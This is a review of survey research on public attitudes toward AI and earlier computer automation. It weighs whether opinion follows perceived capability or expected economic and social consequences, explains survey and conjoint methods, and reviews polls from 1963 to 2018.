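# Public attitudes toward AI: economic and social consequences versus technical capability

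## Two questions about AI and how surveys tell them apart

Public opinion of artificial intelligence (AI) covers whether people outside the field welcome the technology, what they expect from it and how tightly they want governments to control it. Pollsters asked Americans about computers as early as 1963, but most research on AI itself is recent. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies published since 2011, more than half of them from 2023 or 2024. About 28% dealt with the United States, almost three times the share of any other country.

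Researchers disagree about what public attitudes toward AI depend on. People may judge AI by what it can do, or by what they expect it to do to jobs, incomes and the power of technology firms. For example, a paralegal who uses AI every day to draft contracts might think it is very good, expect it to do most of her work within five years, and tell a pollster she is against it. A retired electrician who has tried a chatbot twice might think it is overrated and tell the same pollster he doesn't mind it. If people liked AI in proportion to how good they thought it was, the paralegal would view it more favorably than the electrician.

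The paralegal's view that AI drafts a contract well is a *capability judgement*, a belief about what AI can do, how well, and how soon it will do more. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) lists several questions pollsters use to measure such judgements: whether AI has a given skill, how intelligent it is compared with people, how fast it will advance and when it will match human workers.

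Her expectation that she will lose the job to AI is a *consequence judgement*, a belief about how the use of AI affects people's jobs, incomes, daily lives and institutions. A person may also have views on the *distributional effect* of AI, which is who gains and who loses from it, as distinct from the total gain or loss. For example, someone can believe that AI will make the country richer and that none of the money will reach their own town. A person may also worry about *concentration of power*, in which a few firms or people control AI and its proceeds. Because the same person can expect many good consequences and many bad ones, *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a nine-country study of opinion on military AI, measured perceived benefits to society and perceived risks with two separate sets of questions.

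### The claim and its rival

If attitudes toward AI follow the consequences people expect from it, opinion should change when those expectations change, but change little when people revise only their view of what AI can do. In any one survey, people's judgements about consequences should also predict their support for AI better than their judgements about capability do.

The rival view is that people object to AI because it does not yet work well enough, and that they will object less as it improves. Serious evidence supports this view. *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, describes a 2025 working paper for which Simon Friis and James Riley asked 2,357 American adults whether they would support automation in a range of occupations. Respondents supported automating 30% of the occupations with AI as it stood, and 58% when they imagined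 an AI that outperformed human workers at lower cost.

Friis and Riley also found a small group of occupations, including clergy, childcare workers and therapists, where better AI performance did not change people's opinions. This is *principled objection*, opposition to a use of AI that remains however well the AI performs. It complicates the comparison between capability and consequences, because someone can object to a machine hearing confession without expecting any priest to lose his job. A finding that capability doesn't affect opinion is therefore evidence against the view that capability drives attitudes, but not automatically evidence that economic and social consequences do.

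The two kinds of judgement are hard to separate because an AI can take a job only if it can do it. If the paralegal hears that next year's model will be twice as good, she will probably expect to lose her job sooner. If she then likes AI less, capability has changed her opinion, but only through the expected job loss. Someone who dislikes AI because it keeps making mistakes may like it more after hearing the same thing. In a survey with equal numbers of both, these changes could cancel out, and a careless reader would conclude that capability does not matter to anyone. The Harvard question has a related problem because the imagined AI was cheaper as well as better, and lower cost is an economic consequence for somebody.

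### Four kinds of evidence

A single poll can show that many people worry about jobs, but not that this worry explains their opinion of AI. If a pollster asks about layoffs, inequality and powerful firms but not about how well AI works, consequences will rank first because the poll covered nothing else. To compare judgements about consequences with judgements about capability, the pollster has to ask about both, ask separately about support for AI, and check how strongly each judgement correlates with support.

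Even then, the results depend on how questions are asked and reported. Dreksler and colleagues cite John Zaller's theory that people answer a survey by averaging over whatever considerations are on their minds at the time. A run of questions about layoffs puts layoffs among those considerations, and recent polls on AI give quite different impressions depending on their wording. Only 11% of the questions in the database that Dreksler and colleagues analysed had a "don't know" option, so some of the opinions in this literature probably come from people who had none. Selective reporting also misleads. In one British survey, 43% of adults thought AI's risks and benefits were equal, 28% thought the risks were greater, and 14% thought the benefits were greater. Reporting only the last two figures would show twice as many pessimists as optimists but leave out the largest group.

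In a repeated poll, researchers ask the public the same question over months or years and check whether opinion changed when capability did or when consequences did. Both often change together. If a much better model comes out and forecasts of job losses fill the news, a shift in opinion a month later fits either explanation. The informative periods are those in which capability changed much more than consequences, or the reverse. Long series are also scarce. In January 2025, Dreksler and colleagues knew of no tracker of AI attitudes in the United States, though a German project, MeMo:KI, ran monthly surveys of a thousand people between 2020 and 2024.

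A regression on survey answers estimates how well each answer predicts another when the rest are held fixed. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) used one in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote 71 short statements about what AI might do in the next ten years, such as "AI raises living standards", and had 1,100 German adults each rate 15 of them on how likely, risky and useful they were, and how positive or negative overall. When they averaged the ratings for each statement, perceived risk and benefit together accounted for about 96% of the differences in overall rating. Expected likelihood had almost no correlation with overall rating (0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one).

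This regression result is less impressive than it sounds. Asking whether something is useful is close to asking whether it is positive, and the two ratings had a correlation of 0.90. Likelihood is also only a rough proxy for capability, since respondents rated criminal misuse of AI among the most likely developments. And people who already dislike AI may call it risky for that reason, in which case their attitude would explain the risk rating rather than result from it.

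The German data show a cancelling-out similar to the one described above. When Brauner and colleagues compared people instead of statements, those who thought the developments more likely saw slightly more risk in them (a correlation of 0.21) and slightly more benefit (0.14), and their overall view was neither better nor worse. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) reports that among academic AI experts, however, higher expected likelihood went with higher perceived benefit and a better overall view.

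In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign respondents to see different information or wording. Because the groups otherwise differ only by chance, a difference in their answers that is too large for chance must come from what they saw or read. *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI* (Merritt, Dominski and colleagues, 2025) recruited 2,000 managers in the United States and Britain and showed each of them one of three videos: evidence that AI raises productivity, evidence that it displaces workers, or a placebo. A manager's existing opinion cannot affect which video she gets, which rules out reverse causation. But a video about displacement also shows that machines can do people's work, so an analyst comparing the groups cannot tell which of the two messages had the effect. Survey experiments made up 12.4% of the studies in the review by Biały and colleagues, compared with nearly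 60% for ordinary surveys.

### How a conjoint experiment works

*Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*, a 2013 paper by the political scientists Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, proposed a way around this problem of mixed messages, using a method from market research. In a *conjoint experiment*, respondents choose between profiles whose features the researcher sets at random, so that the effect of each feature can be estimated separately. In one experiment, 311 people chose between pairs of imaginary presidential candidates who differed in eight respects, from religion to military service. The method estimates the *average marginal component effect* (AMCE), which is the average change in the probability that respondents choose a profile when one feature moves from its baseline to another value.

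An invented example shows the arithmetic. A hospital plans to buy an AI system for its billing office, and 1,000 local residents each see two proposals side by side and pick one. The system makes either as many errors as the present staff (the baseline) or half as many. The hospital either keeps all its billing staff (the baseline) or lays off a tenth of them. A computer settles each feature by the equivalent of a coin toss, which gives 2,000 proposals, about 500 of each type. Residents choose the following share of each type:

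| | Keeps all staff | Lays off a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Half as many errors | 72% | 38% |
| As many errors as staff | 64% | 26% |

The AMCE of layoffs is the difference between the column averages. Residents chose (72 + 64) / 2 = 68% of the proposals without layoffs and (38 + 26) / 2 = 32% of those with them, so the AMCE is 32 − 68 = −36 percentage points. The AMCE of accuracy is the difference between the row averages, which are (72 + 38) / 2 = 55% and (64 + 26) / 2 = 45%, so it is +10 points. Hainmueller and colleagues showed that this difference in averages is an unbiased estimate of the AMCE if the computer draws each feature independently, the order of the proposals on the screen doesn't affect choices, and people's earlier choices don't affect their later ones.

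The estimates of −36 and +10 do not prove that residents care more than three times as much about jobs as about accuracy, because the researcher chose how far apart to set the levels of each feature. A system that made five times as many errors as the staff might have put people off more than the layoffs did. The AMCE also averages over the other features. The effect of layoffs was −34 points when the system was accurate and −38 when it was not. If that gap were wider, the average would depend heavily on how many accurate systems the researcher had included. Hainmueller and colleagues recommend giving every combination equal weight unless there is a strong reason to do otherwise.

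Researchers have since run conjoint experiments on AI, including one that covered five countries. In a larger one, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), respondents in seven countries compared ways of regulating AI. They preferred safety to innovation and, overall, government authority to private authority, yet they rated even the less popular options above the midpoint of the scale. An average marginal component effect (AMCE) measures how far a feature shifts people's choices, but not whether they like the options.

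### Who answers

Researchers draw a *probability sample* at random from the population, for example from a list of postal addresses. Anyone can join an *opt-in panel*, often for a reward. With a perfect random sample of 1,000 people, the usual margin of error for a result near 50% is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or about 3 percentage points. This formula covers only chance differences between the sample and the population, not the bias that results when a panel attracts unusual people. Of 112 studies for which Dreksler and colleagues had sampling information, 18% used probability samples and 43% used online samples with no attempt to match the population.

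Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* compares survey answers with official figures on 28 subjects. In the summer of 2021, Pew asked nearly 30,000 American adults the same questions, using three probability-based panels and three opt-in samples. The average error was 2.6 points for the probability-based panels and 5.8 for the opt-in samples. Much of the difference appeared to come from people who click "yes" to everything. Such people will agree both that AI destroys jobs and that it cures diseases, which inflates agreement with whatever the pollster asks about.

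Pew's ranking has critics. In *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic*, Enns and Marshall (2026) argue that random recruitment no longer guarantees accuracy. They have a commercial interest because they work for a survey firm that uses both methods. However, all three probability-based panels in Pew's comparison did overstate turnout in the 2020 election, by 8 or 9 percentage points. Survey responses may now also come from chatbots. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a check that found text probably written by a machine in fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but in around 16% of responses from a thirteenth company.

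A poor sample is less of a problem for survey experiments, because random assignment still makes the groups comparable. However, an effect found among panel members may not hold for the whole country.

### Why consequences might weigh more

Researchers have proposed several reasons why consequences might influence public attitudes more than capability does. One is that consequences are easier to judge. Most people can't say what a language model's technical limits are, but they can notice when a cousin stops getting translation work. In a 2023 British survey cited by Dreksler and colleagues, a third of respondents said they could hardly ever or never recognise when they were using AI. People may also reason from earlier technologies. For example, people in a town that lost its factory to machines may expect AI to have similar effects. Biały and colleagues list such historical legacies, along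 with technical performance, among the things that shape opinion.

Worry about one's own job or income (*personal concern*) is also different from worry about what AI does to the country or to people in general (*concern for society*, which political scientists call sociotropic concern). If concern for society is common, even people in safe jobs will judge AI by its consequences. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* found no differences between occupations in support for regulation, and suggested that this reflects widely shared worry about job displacement. That inference is weak, since people can want AI regulated for reasons unrelated to work.

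Finally, people may distrust the firms that deploy AI. Dreksler and colleagues found that people have only low to moderate trust in technology companies to govern themselves. People who doubt that a firm will share the gains have little reason to welcome a better product from it.

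## Surveys about computers and automation, 1963 to 1983

In 1963, when most Americans had never used a computer, Robert S. Lee surveyed the US public about "electronic brain machines", and he published the results in 1970. Lee asked people how far they agreed with a list of statements, 17 of which Agnir (1989) reprints in *A Study of Attitudes About Computers Among Faculty of Three Community Colleges*. Some are about what the machines can do, such as "They can think like a human being thinks" and "They work at lightning speed". Others are about their effects on people, such as that they "help to create unemployment" or will bring "a better way of life for the average man".

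Lee used factor analysis, a method that finds groups of statements people tend to answer alike. Analysts treat each group as expressing one underlying belief, or factor. Lee found two beliefs: that the computer was a useful tool for human purposes, and that it was an awe-inspiring thinking machine that acted more or less on its own. Noble and O'Connor's *Attitudes toward Technology as Predictors of Online Catalog Usage* reports that Lee found the two beliefs to be independent.

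Two beliefs are statistically independent when knowing what a person thinks about one doesn't help predict what they think about the other. Suppose 600 people out of 1,000 see the computer as a useful tool, and 400 out of the 1,000 see it as a thinking machine. If the beliefs are independent, 40% of each group will hold the thinking-machine view, which is 240 of the 600 who see the computer as a useful tool and 160 of the 400 who don't. Some versions of factor analysis force the factors to be uncorrelated, so the evidence for independence is stronger when each person's total scores on the two groups of statements are also unrelated.

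Lee's result means that a single scale from "for computers" to "against computers" would have missed much of what people thought. People who were in awe of the machines were neither more nor less likely than others to consider them useful. This doesn't fit well with the view that people like a technology in proportion to how powerful they think it is. However, Lee's two factors don't correspond exactly to judgements about capability and consequences. Believing that a machine can think is a judgement about capability, but finding it "strange and frightening", a phrase from another of his statements, is a feeling.

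Noble and O'Connor later put some of Lee's statements to library users at an Australian university and got 271 usable sets of answers. Like Lee, they found two factors, which they called distrust and positive acceptance. In this sample, people who believed in the computer's power tended to score somewhat higher on both. Agreement that "there is no limit to what these computers can do" had a correlation of 0.32 with distrust and 0.48 with acceptance. For the statement that computers make important decisions better than people, the correlations were 0.33 and 0.32.

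### Threats to one's own job and to other people's

In 1965 the pollster Louis Harris asked Americans whether they felt threatened by automation at work. Only 8% did, according to Marist Poll's *Time Machine*, and more than three in four said it would make no difference. Marist Poll concludes that people then saw technology more as a help with work than as a replacement for workers. But the question measured only personal concern, which isn't enough to support that conclusion. A bookkeeper who felt safe in 1965 may still have expected factory workers to lose their jobs to automation.

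In June 1971, interviewers for Canada's federal Department of Communications questioned a modified probability sample of 1,030 people in their homes. Social Survey Research Centre's *The Public Looks at Computer Services* (1972) reports that 71% agreed that computers would cause unemployment. This was the majority view among both blue-collar workers (74%) and professionals and managers (60%). Only 11% of respondents thought computers would change their own lives entirely or a great deal, while 36% expected that much change in society and 50% expected it in the lives of children.

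Among the same people, 53% agreed that there was almost no limit to what computers could do, but only 16% chose "intelligent machine" as the best description of a computer. Most (60%) chose "very efficient mathematical machine", and 19% chose "another appliance". Only 14% thought computers could think the way humans can. Many Canadians apparently believed that a machine could have almost unlimited uses without being able to think like a human.

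The Social Survey Research Centre also ran a factor analysis on 27 questions. The largest factor, "depersonalization/loss of control", combined the fear of unemployment with beliefs that people were going too far with computers, that individuals were becoming numbers, and that computers threatened family life. Beliefs about what computers could do, including whether they had any limits and whether they could think like humans, formed a separate and much smaller factor. Expected benefits, such as a higher standard of living and better education, formed another. Fear of job losses was therefore more closely associated with other fears about society than with belief in computers' abilities. The seven factors accounted for only 53% of the variation in answers, which the centre attributed partly to public confusion about computers.

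One Canadian result favors the rival view that performance matters. Respondents who had experienced trouble with computer errors, for example in a bill, scored about half a standard deviation lower on expected benefits than those who had not. (The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around the average.) The gap was the same size whether or not respondents saw the computer as a mathematical machine. People who already disliked computers may have been quicker to blame them for a wrong bill, so the errors did not necessarily cause the low scores. But anyone arguing that capability never mattered to the public has to explain this gap.

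### What Californians thought of existing technologies

*They Watch and Wonder* (La Porte and Metlay, 1973) reports the most detailed survey of the period, conducted in California in the summer of 1972. Interviewers asked a random sample of 980 adults how much each of five existing technologies had changed "life in general" for better or worse. *Public attitudes toward present and future technologies* (La Porte and Metlay, 1974) describes a second round in the spring of 1974, with a new sample of 316 people and a few more technologies.

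| Technology | Better, 1972 | Worse, 1972 | Better, 1974 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household appliances | 93% | 4% | 87% |
| Automobiles | 73% | 16% | 72% |
| Automated factories | 64% | 19% | 67% |
| Space program | 61% | 20% | 65% |
| Atomic bomb | 49% | 46% | 26% |
| Computers | not asked | not asked | 73% |

Automated factories were the item closest to the present subject, and Californians who thought they had improved life outnumbered those who thought they had made it worse by more than three to one. The three-point rise by 1974 is within the margin of error. La Porte and Metlay also reinterviewed 472 of the original respondents, and about two-thirds rated automated factories within one step of their earlier rating, so most people evidently had a fairly settled opinion.

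The large change was in ratings of the atomic bomb, which had not become less powerful in the meantime. Opinion of a technology can therefore change while its capability stays the same. The percentages probably exaggerate the change, since the bomb's average rating fell only from 3.57 to 3.12.

La Porte and Metlay combined the five ratings from 1972 into an index and compared it across social groups. About 30% of people with family or personal incomes under $3,000 thought that technology had on the whole made life worse, compared with 13% of those with $20,000 or more. The groups were small (99 and 71 people), but the difference is larger than chance would normally produce, and by 1974 the gap between rich and poor had widened. The researchers suspected that how people experienced "technology's gifts" depended on their social class. If so, this is an early sign that people judge technology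 by how its effects are distributed.

The evidence for that reading is thin. The index includes nuclear weapons and the space program, whose effects on a poor family's budget are hard to trace. Answers did not differ systematically by occupation, as they might have if people were thinking of jobs lost to automated factories. Political ideology mattered more than income. Among strong liberals, 40% thought technology had made life worse, compared with 14% of strong conservatives. Some of those liberals may have objected to nuclear weapons on principle, whatever their own circumstances.

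### Twelve new technologies

La Porte and Metlay also wanted to know why people supported some new technologies and opposed others. They asked about twelve, including nuclear power, organ transplants, genetic engineering, missile defense and computerized data banks on the public. For each, respondents said how strongly they supported or opposed it, how sure they were that it would have good results, and how sure they were that it would have bad ones. They also said how much it would change their own lives and most people's lives.

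On a scale from −3 to +3, average support ranged from 1.83 for urban rail to −0.79 for data banks. Respondents opposed data banks even though they expected them to change their own lives more than organ transplants or cable television would, both of which they supported.

The researchers then ran a regression for each technology, to see which of these judgements predicted support. They measured everything in standard deviations so that the effects could be compared. For data banks, the result was:

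support = 0.37 × certainty of benefit − 0.36 × certainty of harm + 0.14 × opinion of existing technologies

A respondent whose certainty of benefit was one standard deviation above average would therefore be 0.37 standard deviations more supportive than average, other things being equal. If her certainty of harm was equally high, the two effects would almost cancel. Expected changes to her own life and to other people's lives don't appear in the formula because neither had an effect distinguishable from zero.

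Results for the other technologies were similar. Certainty of benefit had an effect between 0.34 and 0.49 for every technology except urban rail, which nearly everyone liked. Expected change in people's lives usually had no detectable effect, and any effect it did have was small. Together, the predictors accounted for 14% (urban rail) to 53% (missile defense) of the variation in support.

This kind of formula adds up benefit and harm as if each affected support separately. When La Porte and Metlay split the respondents into smaller and smaller groups, they found that expected harm mattered mainly to people who were unsure about the benefits. Those who felt sure of the benefits mostly supported the technology whatever they thought of its drawbacks. On average, about 30% of respondents were unsure about both the benefits and the harm. The researchers thought persuasion could shift this group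 a great deal in either direction.

Californians reported how much their lives would change, but not whether the change would be welcome. Their answers therefore don't show that they cared about good and bad results in general but not about what would happen to themselves. A commuter who expected a new rail line to save him an hour a day and a bus driver who expected to lose her job because of it could both have answered "very much". Their opposite opinions would cancel out in the regression, and the personal stakes that produced both opinions would appear to have no effect.

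Being sure that nuclear power will have "beneficial results" is close to supporting it, as with the usefulness ratings in the German study by Brauner and colleagues. The regressions do show that Californians could tell benefits from harms and considered both, but they give little evidence of which benefits and harms people had in mind.

### Jobs as a criterion, and who should decide

La Porte and Metlay listed seven considerations and asked how important each should be in deciding whether to develop a technology. Respondents then ranked the seven. Employment came first, with an average rank of 3.00, ahead of pollution (3.16), making life enjoyable (3.33), taxes (3.71) and the effect on poor people (3.76). The image of the United States (5.05) and leisure time (5.96) came well behind. When respondents rated each consideration separately, however, more called pollution "extremely important"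 (72%) than employment (61%).

This ranking held across income groups, occupations and races, so people with secure jobs were concerned about employment too. But the list included only consequences, so the ranking can't show that people cared more about employment than about performance.

Ranking employment first did not necessarily mean expecting technology to destroy jobs. In the 1974 survey, 49% of Californians thought that further technological development would help to provide jobs, and 24% thought it would make the problem worse. In Creative Computing's *Survey of Public Attitudes Toward Computers in Society* (1976), about a quarter of respondents thought computers took more jobs than they created. Both pessimistic shares are far below the 71% of Canadians who had agreed that computers would cause unemployment. National differences may explain part of the gap, but so may the wording.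 Someone who thought computers would put typists out of work but create more jobs overall would count as worried only on the Canadian question.

La Porte and Metlay also asked who had the most and least say over technology, and who should. The questions covered six decisions, such as how to ration electricity in a shortage and how to use computerized information about individuals, and offered eight answers, including technical experts and "no one". On all six decisions, respondents thought the public had the least influence and should have the most. For computerized information, they saw government leaders as the most influential group, followed by business leaders and technical experts, who were almost level. They wanted the public to have the most influence and technical experts the second most. Government leaders came seventh in this preferred ranking and business leaders last, below "no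 one".

Respondents ranked business leaders below "no one" on all six decisions. This looks like an early form of the worry about concentration of power that pollsters now ask about in AI surveys. Technical experts ranked high, which suggests that people's main doubt was not whether the machines would work. If it had been, they would have had reason to doubt the engineers too. La Porte and Metlay inferred that the public trusted experts on matters of fact but distrusted the values of officials and businessmen. That fits the rankings, although the interviewers did not ask respondents why they trusted one group more than another.

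### Was the objection to capability or to its use?

La Porte and Metlay's conclusion from these results was close to the claim that attitudes follow consequences. Poor and rich Californians disagreed about the technologies already in use, as did liberals and conservatives, but these groups did not disagree systematically about the twelve new ones. The researchers reasoned that if people disliked what technology could do, the same groups should have objected to the new capabilities too. They suggested that hostility to technology "arises from the ways it is applied rather than from its inherent capabilities". In another paper on the 1972 survey, La Porte rejected the charge that people who felt uneasy about technology were anti-rational, because this did not explain their unease.

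The argument has a serious weakness, because the interviewers introduced each new technology by its promised function. Organ transplants, for example, were operations "so that people's diseased or injured organs could be replaced", and data banks would give administrators up-to-date facts for their decisions. La Porte and Metlay did this deliberately, because they thought the social meaning of a technology lay in what it let people do. But respondents therefore heard about the capability and the benefit in the same sentence. No one heard about a transplant operation that worked just as well but only the rich could afford, or about one that was open to everybody but often failed. Without such comparisons, it is impossible to tell whether people were responding to the capability or to the benefit.

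The missing group differences may have other explanations. The two lists contained different technologies, and a poor family that couldn't afford a car or a dishwasher had an obvious reason to rate those lower. People may also have had vaguer opinions about space travel to Mars than about cars, and vague answers make differences between groups harder to see. La Porte and Metlay acknowledged that some people probably answer questions about science and technology more or less at random.

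A survey experiment could have tested the idea directly by telling half of the respondents that a nuclear plant would lower everyone's electricity bills, and the other half that the same plant would only raise its owners' profits. Any difference in support would have come from the consequences. Without such an experiment, the inference about application and capability is a reasonable guess that the California data do not contradict.

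### Morrison's Australian survey

In 1983 P. R. Morrison published a repeat of Lee's survey, using Lee's questionnaire with students at the University of New England in New South Wales. Lee's largest factor had been the computer as a beneficial tool, but Noble and O'Connor report that Morrison's combined fears that computers would take jobs and dehumanize people with fears about computers' reliability and power over individuals' lives. According to Agnir, Morrison saw signs that attitudes had become more negative over the previous ten years and wondered whether people outside Australia felt the same.

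The size of a factor is a poor measure of how worried people are. The largest factor accounts for most of the differences between respondents' answers. If every student in Morrison's sample had been equally afraid of losing work to computers, their answers would not have differed on this point and no such factor would have appeared. A large fear factor therefore shows that people disagreed about the danger. Finding out whether more people were afraid than in 1963 requires comparing how many agreed with each statement. If opinion did sour, that would count against the idea that people warm to a technology as it improves, because computers became much more capable over the same period.

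In the Canadian survey of 1971, twelve years before Morrison's article, the largest factor was also about fears, including unemployment and depersonalization. That factor drew on nine of the 27 questions, and a questionnaire with many questions about fears tends to produce a large fear factor. This can't explain Morrison's result, because he took his questions from Lee.

Noble and O'Connor's library users came from the same university as Morrison's students, and distrust was their largest factor too. Although 96% of them accepted the library's new computer catalog, many were still suspicious of computers in general. They answered the questions on the catalog terminals, so the sample excluded anyone who refused to use a computer.

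Morrison's survey is especially hard to compare with Lee's because Morrison surveyed students and Lee surveyed the American public. Students are younger and better educated than the public, and many will soon look for their first job, which gives them a particular reason to think about unemployment. Any difference in the results could come from the use of students, the twenty years between the surveys or the change of country. Zoltan and Chapanis surveyed accountants, lawyers, pharmacists and physicians in Baltimore in 1982, at almost the same time as Morrison. Noble and O'Connor report that the useful-tool factor still came first in that survey, with dehumanization second.

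## Polls about robots and AI, 2017 to 2019

Between 1983 and 2003 the US National Science Foundation asked Americans eight times whether computers and factory automation would create more jobs than they eliminated. Pollsters took up the subject again in the 2010s. Axios' *Americans just don't fear robots* (2017) attributes the new surveys largely to a 2013 estimate by Oxford University researchers that 47% of American jobs were at risk from computerization.

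People at the time often didn't know when they were using AI. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, asked 493 Americans which of ten products used it. All ten did, or used machine learning. Of those asked, 63% picked virtual assistants such as Siri, but only 36% picked Google Search and 28% picked film or book recommendations. Carelessness explains some of this. When the researchers asked another group which products used robotics, about a third didn't tick industrial robots. Still, most people answering these polls were probably judging AI by what they had read about it, or by the pollster's description.

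### Four scenarios from Pew

In May 2017 Pew Research Center surveyed 4,135 adults from a panel it had recruited at random. *Automation in Everyday Life* (Smith and Anderson, 2017) reports their reactions to four scenarios: machines doing most of the jobs people do now, driverless vehicles, a robot that looks after an older person at home, and a computer program that scores job applicants and decides whom to hire. Everyone answered questions about the first two. A random half read about the robot carer and the other half about the hiring program.

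| Scenario | Realistic | Enthusiastic | Worried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines doing many human jobs | 77% | 33% | 72% |
| Hiring by algorithm | 59% | 22% | 67% |
| Driverless vehicles | not asked | 40% | 54% |
| Robot carers | 59% | 44% | 47% |

For driverless vehicles, Pew asked about timing instead, and about two-thirds of respondents expected most vehicles to be driverless within 50 years.

Perceived feasibility alone doesn't explain how much people worried about each scenario. The job scenario ranked first for both realism and worry. But although respondents found robot carers and hiring programs equally realistic, the share worried was 20 percentage points higher for hiring programs. Differences between the two groups of respondents can't explain that gap either, because Pew assigned people to the groups at random. The scenarios differed in too many other ways for the comparison to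 show what caused the worry.

Smith and Anderson do not report how worried people were according to how realistic they found the job scenario. They do compare people by how much they had heard about the idea, which went closely with finding it realistic:

| Had heard about machines doing many jobs | Extremely realistic | Enthusiastic | Worried |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lot | 48% | 47% | 76% |
| A little | 14% | 30% | 72% |
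| Nothing | 4% | 18% | 69% |

People who had heard a lot were twelve times as likely as those who had heard nothing to find the scenario extremely realistic, but only seven percentage points more likely to be worried. In groups this small, a seven-point difference could be due to chance. The difference in enthusiasm was much larger, at 29 points. Among those who had heard a lot, the enthusiastic and worried shares add up to 123%, so at least 23% must have been both.

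This is some evidence that believing in the technology did not by itself make people fear it. The evidence is indirect, though, because people who read a lot about automation may already like technology more, and that could have hidden any worry that came from believing in it.

### Reasons for saying no

Many of the objections respondents gave in Pew's survey were judgements about what AI can do. These are the survey's best evidence for the rival view, that people object to AI because it doesn't work well enough. Most people (56%) did not want to ride in a driverless vehicle. Of those who did not, 42% said they didn't trust the technology or didn't want to give up control, and 30% mentioned safety. If a program did the hiring, 76% would not want to apply for the job, and the most common reason (41%) was that software can't capture what an applicant is really like.

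Reactions to robot carers were harder to classify. Among those who didn't want one, 54% said that a robot could not supply human touch or compassion, while only 12% feared that it would make mistakes. Some of the 54% may have objected in principle, while others may have simply doubted that anyone could build a compassionate robot.

These questions were about personal use, so performance was an obvious thing to mention. A passenger in a driverless taxi has good reason to think first about whether it will crash. When Pew asked what would happen if driverless vehicles became widespread, 81% of respondents expected many people who drive for a living to lose their jobs, and 39% expected fewer deaths and injuries on the roads.

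### Inequality and limits on automation

In the job scenario, respondents imagined that machines could do most human work. Most (76%) thought inequality between rich and poor would become much worse, and only 25% thought the economy would create many new, better-paying jobs. Many also doubted the overall economic gain, with only 43% expecting the economy to become much more efficient.

The most popular policy response was to limit machines mostly to dangerous or unhealthy work, which 85% of respondents favored. A guaranteed income for all Americans had 60% support, and 58% favored a national program that would pay people to do tasks even if machines could do them faster or more cheaply. Democrats were twice as likely as Republicans to support the guaranteed income (77% to 38%), but the parties barely differed on limiting machines to dangerous work.

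Pew also asked people whether businesses are justified in replacing workers if machines do better work at lower cost, or whether there should be limits on how many jobs businesses can replace, even if the machines are better and cheaper. Respondents favored limits by 58% to 41%. Support for limits was 70% among people with no education beyond high school and 41% among college graduates.

Most Americans therefore did not think that machines doing better and cheaper work justified unlimited automation. This is consistent with Friis and Riley's later finding that people would accept a better and cheaper AI in most occupations, because someone can accept such an AI and still want a limit on how many jobs a company may cut. Pew did not ask a comparison group about worse or more expensive machines, so its results can't show whether better performance reduces opposition.

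### The country's jobs and one's own

A few months later, Northeastern University and Gallup surveyed a random sample of 3,297 adults by mail and published the results as *Optimism and Anxiety* (2018). 76% of adults expected AI to fundamentally change how people work and live within ten years, and 77% of that group, or about 59% of all adults, expected the effect to be positive. Zhang and Dafoe later cited the 77%, the survey's most quoted result, as a share of all Americans.

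Everyone was asked about AI's effect on their own lives. 79% said it had been positive so far, and 74% expected it to be positive in ten years. Yet 73% thought AI would eliminate more jobs than it created, and 63% thought it would widen the gap between rich and poor. At least 47% of adults therefore expected both a positive effect on their own lives and a net loss of jobs (74 + 73 − 100).

Expecting job losses evidently didn't turn most people against AI, which is evidence against the simple claim that attitudes follow economic consequences. Attitudes could still depend on AI's consequences more broadly, including convenience. A nurse who used a navigation app every day, for example, could reasonably have called AI good for her life while expecting it to put taxi drivers out of work.

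Comparisons between groups give mixed support to the claim. Blue-collar workers were more likely than white-collar workers to expect net job losses (82% against 71%) and less likely to say AI had been good for their lives (73% against 87%), as one would expect if fear of job losses lowers opinion of AI. By contrast, adults aged 18 to 35 were the most positive about AI's effect on their lives (89%, against 71% of those aged 66 or over), and according to Gallup they were also more likely to expect net job losses (78% against 63%). White-collar workers were also more likely than blue-collar workers to expect AI to widen the gap between rich and poor, even though they viewed it more favorably.

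The survey also found that 73% of adults expected the country to lose jobs overall, but only 23% of workers were worried about losing their own job to new technology. Pew found a similar gap. While 77% of adults thought it realistic that machines might do many human jobs, 30% of workers thought machines were likely to do most of their own job within their lifetimes. Pew Research Center's *How Americans see automation and the workplace in 7 charts* (2019) also found that most workers didn't expect automation to affect their own type of work.

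Aaron Smith, who led the 2017 study, told Axios that for many people "this isn't real until it actually happens to them". However, people can consistently believe that AI will reduce the number of jobs and that their own jobs are safe. If AI eliminated one job in ten and created none, everyone who predicted a net loss would be right, and so would the nine workers in ten who thought their own jobs were safe. A better sign of wishful thinking is that 77% of the public expected machines to replace fast food workers, but only 42% of workers in hospitality and service expected to be replaced themselves. This comparison is rough, since hotel managers also work in hospitality.

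In Pew's survey, 6% said they had lost a job, pay or hours because their employer had automated some of the work. Of these, 57% expected machines to do most of their job eventually, compared with 28% of other workers. But they were also about three times as likely as other Americans to be very enthusiastic about machines doing human jobs. This result is uncertain because the group included only 192 people and young adults were especially likely to be in it. Still, it suggests that being harmed by automation did not reliably make people hostile to it.

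People outside the United States also expected job losses. In 2018 Pew surveyed people in ten advanced and emerging economies, and many feared that automation would eliminate jobs and increase inequality (Wike and Stokes, 2018, *In Advanced and Emerging Economies Alike, Worries About Job Automation*). The survey covered more than 9,600 people, according to a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin (2018, *In advanced and emerging economies alike, Worries about job automation*). Large majorities in every country expected that within 50 years machines would do much of the work then done by humans.

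### Support for developing AI in 2018

Zhang and Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults in June 2018. After reading a short definition of AI and five examples of its uses, 41% supported developing it and 22% opposed it. Another 28% were neutral, and 10% didn't know.

Support was higher among people with more money, education and technical experience:

| | Support | | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-year college degree | 57% | High school or less | 29% |
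| Household income over $100,000 | 59% | Household income under $30,000 | 33% |
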